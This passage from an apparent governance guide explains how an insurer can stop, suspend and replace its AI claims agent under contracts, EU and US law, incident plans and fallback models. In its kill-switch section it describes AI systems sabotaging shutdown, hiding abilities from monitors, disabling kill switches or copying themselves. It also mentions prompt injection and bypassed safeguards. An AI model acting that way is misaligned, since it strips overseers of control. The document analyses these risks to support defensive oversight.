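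Some of these changes follow from US procurement law, so a private company can't simply demand the same. But the document shows that OpenAI can run its service without a right to suspend this customer for every policy breach.

A company with 20 employees that accepts the terms by clicking a box will probably get none of this. It is least likely to get its own deferral period, a guaranteed substitute, higher liability limits, fee relief during a government order or a right to leave an annual contract early. Each of these costs the vendor money or requires it to treat one customer differently. The company has a better chance of getting written reasons and a support contact, especially if it pays for a higher level of support or buys through a reseller that can negotiate for it.

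Small customers can make up for some of the missing contract rights through how they buy and use the service. A monthly subscription costs more than an annual one but limits the loss if the service stops, and with usage-based pricing the customer pays less for a month when the model is unavailable. Weekly exports give the customer a recent copy of its data even if the vendor doesn't allow exports during a suspension. A small customer should also put the renewal date in its calendar, because Salesforce subscriptions renew for another year unless one side gives notice at least 30 days before the term ends (11.2).

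## What the law requires of vendors and customers

EU law requires a way to stop an AI system only if the system is high-risk, and that duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest. The Dutch insurer's claims agent probably isn't high-risk. But as a financial company, the insurer must already be able to leave its technology suppliers, and EU law gives most cloud customers a right to switch provider. The United States has no federal law requiring kill switches, but its government used export controls to stop Fable 5 in June 2026. A bill in Congress would create a power designed for such stops.

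### Duties to stop in the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider of an AI system, which develops it or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, or customer. Three of the Act's articles deal with stopping a high-risk system. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
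|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure |
| 20 | Provider | If the system may break the Act's rules, immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint trained people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |

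A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

Article 14 requires the stop to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". Few controls on today's platforms clearly do that. A quarantine in Copilot Studio, for example, might leave a claim half processed. However, the article requires oversight measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so there is room for argument about how much unfinished work a stop may leave.

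Article 20 requires the vendor to disable an agent in some cases. It sets no notice period for deployers, and a vendor that must act immediately may have no time to warn them.

A deployer's duty to suspend an agent depends on whether the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An insurer's agent that refuses valid claims from people of a particular ethnic origin would do so, and the insurer would also have to inform the provider and the authorities. An agent that pays fraudsters costs the insurer money but may not meet that test. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules, but the provision that allows this doesn't mention suspension, so an insurer should assume that the duty to suspend still applies.

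These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

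Systems already in use before the new dates are mostly exempt. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the requirements apply to them only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. The Act's wording is "significant changes in their designs", which leaves unclear whether replacing the model counts. If it does, a platform vendor could bring a customer's older high-risk agent under the full rules by replacing its model.

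### Would the claims agent count as high-risk?

Annex III covers AI for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. The claims agent handles household insurance and decides claims instead of setting prices, so it falls outside this entry on both counts. No other entry fits it.

The agent would probably become high-risk if the insurer used it to set individual health insurance premiums. The insurer's ServiceNow agent probably would too if it began evaluating employees' performance from their support tickets.

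In either case the insurer would probably become the provider as well as the deployer, because Article 25 gives the provider's duties to whoever turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The insurer would then be responsible for a working stop function on software that Microsoft or ServiceNow operates. It could demand technical help from the original provider, unless that company had clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The insurer would also need written agreements with the suppliers of its model and tools, covering the information and access it needs to comply. The July amendment added fines for breaking these rules on cooperation and written agreements.

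Some duties apply whatever the risk level. Since August 2026, the law has required that people using the insurer's chat agent can tell they are dealing with AI. EU data protection law may also entitle a policyholder to have a person review an automatic refusal, but neither rule requires a stop button.

### Leaving a supplier under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU regulation on technology risk in finance. It has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers most insurers. It requires them to be able to end their contracts with technology suppliers and keep operating, but it doesn't require a kill switch.

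Article 28 lists circumstances in which the insurer's contract must let it terminate:

- the supplier seriously breaks the law or the contract
- monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the supplier's performance, including material changes to the arrangement
- the supplier shows weaknesses in managing technology risk
- the supervisor can no longer supervise the insurer effectively because of the contract

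Replacing the model could fall under the second of these if it made the agent's decisions noticeably worse. The insurer would need evidence of the decline, such as results from a fixed set of test claims.

DORA requires more when a service supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would materially harm the company's finances or the continuity of its services. The insurer then needs a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must provide for a transition period during which the supplier continues the service. The contract must also give the insurer the right to monitor the supplier's performance continuously, which should help with Salesforce's restriction on monitoring.

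Claims handling as a whole is probably a critical or important function, but an agent that decides only small claims may not be if claims handlers can take over its work within a day. The insurer must make that assessment itself and be able to defend it to its supervisor.

These duties fall mainly on the insurer, so a vendor may refuse the required terms. If it does, the insurer can't properly use the service for that function. The insurer should ask Microsoft and Salesforce for their terms for financial companies before relying on their general terms.

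DORA also can't keep a withdrawn model running. A transition period helps when the insurer chooses to leave Microsoft, but a supplier under a government order may have no service left to provide.

The regulation can force a customer to stop an agent. EU supervisors designated Microsoft as a critical technology provider in November 2025. If such a provider leaves serious risks unresolved, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial companies to suspend their use of its service. The order would go to the insurer, which would have to stop its agent even if the agent was working normally.

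### Switching provider under the Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the Data Act has given customers of cloud services, including rented software and platforms, a right to move to another provider or to their own computers. The vendor may require at most two months' notice, and the move should then take no more than 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the vendor can extend the transition to up to seven months. Salesforce's switching clause follows the same basic timetable.

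During a switch, the vendor must help the customer and keep the service running. Afterwards, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. Vendors may charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it. They can still claim a penalty if the customer ends a fixed-term contract early.

If the insurer switched vendors, it could take its data and probably the agent's instructions, but not Copilot Studio's harness or the model. For services like these, the vendor has to provide open interfaces and export data in a usable format. It doesn't have to make the agent work elsewhere, so the insurer would have to rebuild and retest the agent.

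This right is too slow to help in an emergency. An insurer that gave notice on the day its agent stopped might complete the move three months later. The switching rules also give customers no right to have a suspended agent restored or a replaced model brought back.

### How export controls can stop a model

US export law lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and, under the deemed export rule, to foreigners inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig calls the June directive the first known use of this authority against a particular frontier (most advanced) AI model.

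Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, and guessing was risky because a company can face civil penalties for an unlawful export even if it didn't intend one. Wilful violations can lead to prison sentences.

Customers may have obligations too. According to Greenberg Traurig, a company may have to control who reaches a restricted model through its own tools and agents, as well as who logs in directly. An American company could therefore break the rules if its agent passed a foreign employee's question to a restricted model.

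This law less clearly covers AI models offered online. A user who asks Claude a question receives text, not a copy of the model, and the department's earlier advice to cloud companies distinguished letting someone use software remotely from sending them a copy. Anthropic complied under protest instead of testing the point in court. A challenge would have been difficult anyway, because Congress exempted decisions under the main export control law from most of the usual judicial review.

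### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, which would give the government a more direct power. The details here come from a draft of the bill dated 13 July.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require a company to cut off particular users, stop the model from answering, or shut it down. It would have to be proportionate to the incident.

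The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It applies only to companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that operates a system incorporating someone else's model can qualify, so an order might go to Microsoft as well as to Anthropic or OpenAI. The insurer would almost certainly be too small to qualify.

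Before issuing an order, the Secretary must find that at least one of these incidents has occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
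- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these has no minimum level of harm. Read broadly, it might cover an agent that repeatedly pursues the wrong goal in a routine task. The finding is otherwise narrow, because it requires that an incident has already happened, however serious the risk.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Fable 5 case and to July's attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Probably neither would have justified an order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers had deliberately bypassed the safeguards,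 and there was no public evidence of harm on the scale the bill requires.

Customers would get no guaranteed warning. The company would have to notify users and operators of the order and its likely effect on them "as soon as practicable". It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives the company's customers no appeal of their own, and the order would have no expiry date.

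A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Companies would also have to maintain a working shutdown capability at all times or face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

The bill isn't law. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse in January and somebody will have to reintroduce it. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a similar bill, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected no progress on AI legislation.

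Article 93 of the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

| | US export controls | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Grounds | National security; few details given in June | A listed incident has occurred | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
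| Notice to customers | None required | From the company, as soon as practicable | None specified |
| Challenge | Appeal within the department; little court review | Reconsideration, then a federal court | Normally at least ten working days to respond first; EU courts afterwards |

### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

Supporters of the bill argue that a company's own promise to stop a dangerous system isn't enough. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in a statement to Roll Call (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026) that no law guarantees that developers can shut their models down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let people drive faster, and expects customers to trust developers that have these controls. Lieu also wants a clear legal process in place of the export law that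 the government had to use "awkwardly" in June.

That last argument is the most persuasive for customers. The government has already shown that it will stop a model even without a dedicated law, so a law that defines the grounds for doing so, requires a proportionate response and allows court review would be an improvement.

Developers have reason to worry about a wrong decision. Anthropic's dispute with the government in June was over evidence and procedure. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes Anthropic's view that no current model is likely to resist every jailbreak. The bill addresses part of Anthropic's objection by requiring an incident, but a developer could still lose a week's business before getting its first answer.

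Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* questions whether a kill switch would work, since advanced models may hide their motives, disable the switch or copy themselves elsewhere. A shutdown order works best when one company controls all the computers running the model, and would be much less effective against copies on other people's machines.

The main concern for business customers is sudden disruption. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent tied directly to one model would break instantly, and advises companies to build agents that can change models. Gartner sells advice on such decisions, and it calls disruption highly probable without publishing an estimate. Its warning is correct for agents that call a model directly, but an agent on a platform that substitutes models automatically may keep running and make worse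 decisions.

The bill calls for the government to consider milder measures, including moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, when it writes the detailed rules. Customers would benefit if the final law required such a measure wherever it was safe, and set an expiry date for every order.

### Notice of a model change

None of these laws requires a vendor to give the insurer a fixed number of days' notice before replacing the model its claims agent runs on. For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions that describe the changes the provider had planned at the initial assessment. The customer therefore learns what may change, but not necessarily when.

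DORA comes closer by requiring suppliers that support critical or important functions to report developments that could materially affect their ability to meet the agreed service levels. A change to a less accurate model may not need reporting if the contract measures only uptime, but it probably would if the contract also sets a standard for correct decisions.

A supplementary EU regulation from 2025 covers subcontractors that support these functions. It requires the insurer's contract to give the insurer enough notice of a material change in subcontracting to assess the risk and object before the change takes effect. This could apply to Microsoft's move to a new model supplier, but probably not to its replacement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, because Anthropic made both.

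The insurer therefore has to secure notice and testing time through its contracts. The agreed service levels should also cover the accuracy of the agent's decisions, so that Microsoft can't treat a less accurate replacement as a routine update.

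## Deciding who acts and keeping work going

The Dutch insurer should decide before an incident who may stop its claims agent and who may restart it. One person should be able to stop the agent without asking anybody, since a mistaken stop only wastes some staff time. Restarting it should require two people, because a mistake there can send out more wrong payments. The insurer also needs a way to handle claims while the agent is off. A tested fallback model saves the most work, but trained staff are the only option that works no matter which supplier caused the stop.

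### Four events and who decides

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, recommends making decision rights clear from the start. For the claims agent, the insurer could divide them like this:

| Event | Who detects it | Who may stop the agent without asking | Whom they tell | What to save | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
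| Harmful action | Claims handlers, payment staff, policyholders | Duty claims manager, on-call administrator, owner of the payment system | Head of claims, IT security | The claim, the agent's tool calls, payment orders, instructions, model name | Head of claims and head of IT security |
| Vendor security alert | Microsoft or another supplier | On-call administrator; Microsoft, on its own service | IT security, head of claims, data protection officer | The alert, sign-in logs, a list of the agent's credentials | Head of IT security, after replacing the credentials, and head of claims |
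| Sudden loss of the model | Monitoring of errors and answers; supplier notices | Duty claims manager, on-call administrator | Head of claims, the staff planner, partners with deadlines | Time of the last normal answer, error messages, claims handled since | Head of claims and an administrator, on a tested model |
| Unexplained change in behaviour | Regular test claims; handlers who see more reopened cases | Duty claims manager, on-call administrator | Head of claims, IT, Microsoft support | Old and new test results, example claims, versions of instructions and documents | Head of claims and an administrator, after a new test |

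The duty claims manager needs both permission to stop the agent and a way to do it, either a role that can disable the agent or a lock in the payment system. The manager should test that control once before relying on it.

Stopping an agent doesn't repair what it has done. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The insurer should put a named person in charge of recovering payments and correcting letters, and keep the agent off until that person knows which cases need repair.

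*The AI Incident Runbook* (tianpan.co, 2026) suggests estimating the number of affected records by multiplying the agent's scope, its speed and the time before anyone notices the fault. The blog's example multiplies only the last two. An agent that processes 1,000 records a day for 30 days affects 30,000, and the two million records it could reach are only an upper limit. If the claims agent settles 1,400 cases a day and somebody notices a fault after three days, staff may have to recheck 4,200 decisions.

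Some faults call for less than a full stop. *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports an interview with Bhakti Pitre, a ServiceNow executive. She would only pause and investigate an agent that stops producing results, but she would "pull the plug" on one that is allowed to give 10% discounts and starts giving 100% after an attacker plants hidden instructions. For the claims agent, the middle step is to remove its permission to order payments and let it keep drafting letters that a person checks. Pitre also wants whoever stops an agent to know which business processes depend on it. The insurer should work this out beforehand so that nobody has to trace dependencies while payments are going out.

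A security alert may arrive after the damage, as it did in the Drift attack, so the insurer has to stop the agent and replace every credential it could use. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* quotes Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket, who recommends a separate key for each agent so that staff can tell which one is running up charges. Separate keys also let the insurer revoke the claims agent's access without stopping its other agents.

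Losing a model may not produce an error, because Copilot Studio can switch to Microsoft's default model. A monitor that only counts failed requests would miss the switch, so the insurer should also send a few test claims every hour and compare the decisions with earlier ones.

An unexplained change in an agent's behavior is the hardest event to judge. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that ordinary incident plans assume that systems behave the same way every time. An agent may handle a claim wrongly once and correctly on the next try, so one correct result doesn't show that it is working properly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, recommends keeping a way to return to a known good version. On a rented platform, the insurer can restore its old instructions,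 but it can bring back an old model only during Microsoft's 30-day deferral.

### Evidence that disappears

*The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* (Nakash, 2026) warns that evidence may be spread over identity, application and vendor logs, and that the customer may not control how long each company keeps its logs. The insurer doesn't hold all the evidence either. The blog tianpan.co adds that a fault can become impossible to reproduce once the model has changed. The on-call administrator should therefore export the logs on the first day, even if the investigation starts a week later.

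The agent could destroy evidence if it has permission to delete records. According to TechInformed, the Five Eyes agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The insurer can go further and give the agent no access to its own logs. Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix told IT Brew that companies should deactivate an agent without fully removing it, and archive its prompts, knowledge articles and guardrails.

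### Conflicts with the vendor

Whoever can stop further harm should act first, and sometimes only the vendor can. Suppose the insurer has quarantined the claims agent, but a task that began earlier keeps sending letters. Only Microsoft can end that task directly. NHIMG, which publishes advice on the security of machine identities, recommends that customers in this position save their own records at once and contact the provider without waiting to be sure of the cause.

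The insurer's rule could be to close the agent's access to email and payments, then call Microsoft with the tenant and agent identifiers, the name of an authorised employee, and exactly how it wants the agent stopped. Microsoft has good reason to check the name, since an impostor could ask it to stop someone else's agent. If Microsoft hasn't acted after 30 minutes, the rule could let the on-call administrator disconnect every system the agent can reach, even if other agents lose access too.

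The opposite problem arises when Microsoft stops the agent in the middle of a claim. The insurer can't prevent this, but it can make the half-finished work easy to find. Its own claims system should record each step as it is completed, from the decision to the payment order and the letter. The payment system should accept only one payment per claim number, so that neither a restarted agent nor a claims handler can pay a claim twice. After a stop, a handler finishes the open claims by hand, because a restarted agent might repeat a step that was completed but not recorded.

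A vendor may also restore service before the customer has retested the agent, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier. The insurer should therefore apply its own lock whenever a supplier stops the agent, even though the agent is already off. The simplest lock is to remove the agent's payment permission and switch off its email trigger. If Microsoft then restores the service, the agent still cannot make payments until two people at the insurer have agreed.

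The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing incident procedures. A useful exercise for the insurer is to simulate a "service restored" notice from Microsoft at 3 am and see whether anyone removes the lock without a test.

### Four ways to keep working

| Option | Stops it survives | Stops it doesn't survive | What it costs to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback model on the same platform | Withdrawal of Claude by Anthropic; failure of Claude's host | Suspension by Microsoft; a government order covering both developers | A test at every model change |
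| The customer's own model account | The platform vendor's decision to drop or replace a model | Withdrawal by the model developer; suspension by the platform vendor | A second contract, model fees, keys and monitoring |
| Second platform | Suspension by Microsoft; also withdrawal by Anthropic, if the second agent uses another developer's model | Failure of the insurer's claims or payment system | A second licence, and every change made and tested twice |
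| Staff | Any supplier's stop of the agent | Failure of the insurer's claims or payment system | Training, regular practice and spare hours |

A fallback model on the same platform is the easiest of these to prepare. In Copilot Studio, the insurer should test its agent on each new default model, even if the agent normally runs on Claude. The insurer should also check the separate model settings for deep reasoning, generated answers and prompts, because an agent that uses these features may depend on more than one model.

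OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so one US order could cover both the main model and its substitute. Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, wrote after the June withdrawal that such orders make it risky to rely on technology from a particular country. Copilot Studio offered little protection against that risk in June 2026, because it listed a model from the French developer Mistral only as experimental, not for production use.

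Salesforce provides an automatic fallback for the insurer's Agentforce chat agent when a model fails or responds slowly. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* puts model outages at one or two a quarter, or more. If a request to an OpenAI model fails with certain errors, Agentforce sends it to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If at least 40% of OpenAI traffic fails within 60 seconds, Agentforce sends all requests to Azure, then returns to OpenAI after 20 minutes if the service has recovered. When a request is slow, Agentforce sends a second one and uses whichever answer comes first.

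Because the model stays the same, this fallback should change the agent's decisions very little. Denied access is one of the errors that trigger it, so it might keep the agent running if OpenAI cut off Salesforce's account. But it can't help if the model is withdrawn from both hosts. Salesforce credits this design with 99.99% availability, but that figure doesn't measure how the agent would cope with such a withdrawal. Salesforce's engineers note that sending European requests outside the EU can break compliance rules, so a European customer may have fewer backup locations.

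The insurer's own model account would cover only some of the chat agent's work. Salesforce counts 30% fewer Einstein Requests, its usage units, when customers bring their own model, but they pay the model provider separately, so their total cost may not fall. Such an account did not protect against the June withdrawal.

A second platform gives more protection, but the insurer would have to make every change to both agents. If it changed the excess on household policies and updated only the Copilot Studio agent, the spare agent would apply the old excess when it took over. The spare's credentials would also be a security risk while they were active but unused. A company that can tolerate a few days' delay could instead keep an up-to-date archive of instructions and test claims, and build the second agent only if it needs one.

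### How many staff hours would the insurer need?

All the figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose the claims agent receives 2,000 enquiries a day, including weekends, and settles 70% of them. A person needs 12 minutes for each enquiry. Without the agent, the extra work is:

`2,000 × 0.70 × 12 minutes = 16,800 minutes = 280 hours a day`

| Situation | Settled by the agent | Left for staff | Extra staff-hours a day | Extra over 19 days |
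|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,400 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback model that settles 55% | 1,100 | 900 | 60 | 1,140 |
| No agent | 0 | 2,000 | 280 | 5,320 |

At seven productive hours per person, the insurer would need 40 extra people every day to replace the agent, or nine with the fallback model. If it can spare only 15, they could prevent a backlog with the fallback model. Without it, they can handle 525 of the 1,400 additional enquiries each day, so the backlog grows by 875 a day and reaches 16,625 after 19 days. Clearing it would take the same 15 people another 32 days after the agent returns.

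On these figures, the fallback also takes little staff time to maintain. If each test run leaves 43 claims for a person to review, six runs a year take about 52 hours. During one 19-day loss of the main model, the fallback would save 4,180 hours. Leaving aside model fees and the work of building the tests, it would save more time than the reviews take even if such a loss happened only once in 80 years.

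However, the calculation assumes that the fallback's decisions are right. If 10% of its 1,100 settlements are wrong and each takes two hours to correct, the corrections add 220 hours a day. The total is then 280 hours, the same as with no agent, before counting the harm to policyholders. This comparison favours the staff because it assumes they make no mistakes. The insurer should judge a fallback by its error rate as well as the share of enquiries it settles.

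The advice on tianpan.co is "If in doubt, take it down", because continued harm usually does far more damage than an unnecessary outage. On the figures above, a mistaken stop lasting a quarter of a day would take up 70 of the insurer's staff-hours, or €2,800 at €40 an hour, which is less than six wrong payments of €500. This supports letting the duty claims manager act alone, at least for a stop of a few hours. The head of claims should decide on a stop of several weeks.

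Staff can take over only if they still know how to do the work. A claims handler who has spent their first two years checking an agent's decisions may never have settled a claim from start to finish. The insurer could switch off the email trigger for one morning each quarter, have staff handle the claims that arrive, and record how long each one takes. If staff need 20 minutes per claim instead of 12, losing the agent adds about 467 hours of work a day.

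### A vendor-neutral layer above the models

Gartner and ServiceNow both advise companies to put a layer of software between their work and the models. Gartner's *First Take* on the AI Kill Switch Act calls for a "don't-trust-the-vendor" design with a local proxy that can send requests to a different model, such as an open one on the company's own servers. On ServiceNow's website, Lee (2026) argues in *What happens when your AI gets turned off?* that when a model is suddenly withdrawn, the choice of models probably matters less than having a layer above them that can redirect work and stop rogue agents.

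Such a layer can make switching much faster. GitLab's *AI Gateway* describes how the software company moves features to another model host during an outage. Changing the default model normally takes 30 to 60 minutes, but with the gateway's override an engineer can do it in about two to five. The engineer records a change request and restores the old settings afterwards. GitLab's example moves two features from Google's cloud to Amazon's but keeps the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so this kind of switch would not help if the model itself were withdrawn.

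Switching to a different model is harder because the new one may do the job differently, as Atlassian's customers found when their agents began to ignore attachments. Gartner's promise that a proxy lets companies swap models "seamlessly" therefore applies, at best, only to the connection. Lee also underrates the choice of model. A layer can redirect a claim in a second, but the company needs another model to send it to, and only testing will show whether that model can decide the claim.

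The layer has suppliers too. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway that gives software one way to call many companies' models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two poisoned versions of its package were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. Their code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside address. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index that distributed the package, confirms the attack. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on their systems, and paused new releases until 30 March. Customers who ran its official container image were safe because that image uses fixed versions of its components.

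A gateway is an attractive target because it may hold the keys to every model a company uses. A customer can depend on a gateway without having chosen it. DataRobot's *Configure LLM provider fallback*, for example, explains that the AI platform's automatic fallback uses LiteLLM's router.

ServiceNow has a commercial interest in this advice. Lee published her article four days after Fable 5's withdrawal, and she presents ServiceNow's platform, with its kill switch, as the solution. If ServiceNow suspended the insurer's account, the insurer could lose the tool it had bought for redirecting work when another supplier failed. Anthony also reports that no single provider sees every layer an agent touches. That is a good reason to keep the locks on the payment system and mailbox outside any such product.

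The advice is also hard to apply to the claims agent. Copilot Studio calls the model directly, so the insurer can't simply place its own proxy between Microsoft's harness and Claude. It would have to rebuild the agent on software it runs and have engineers available at night. That may be worthwhile for a company with dozens of its own agents, but an insurer with one claims agent would probably do better to test Microsoft's default model and train its staff.

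An automatic fallback can put an untested model in charge of real payments, wherever the switch is. DataRobot's router moves to the next provider on the customer's list when the first returns an error, which is harmless if the agent only drafts replies. The Five Eyes agencies, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, advise organisations to favour "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the insurer, that means letting a substitute model read claims and draft letters immediately, but requiring a claims handler to approve each payment until the model has passed the insurer's tests. In Copilot Studio, the payment system can't identify which model sent an order, so the hourly test claims have to trigger the approval requirement. For an hour or two after a false alarm, handlers would be approving payments that the agent could have made alone.
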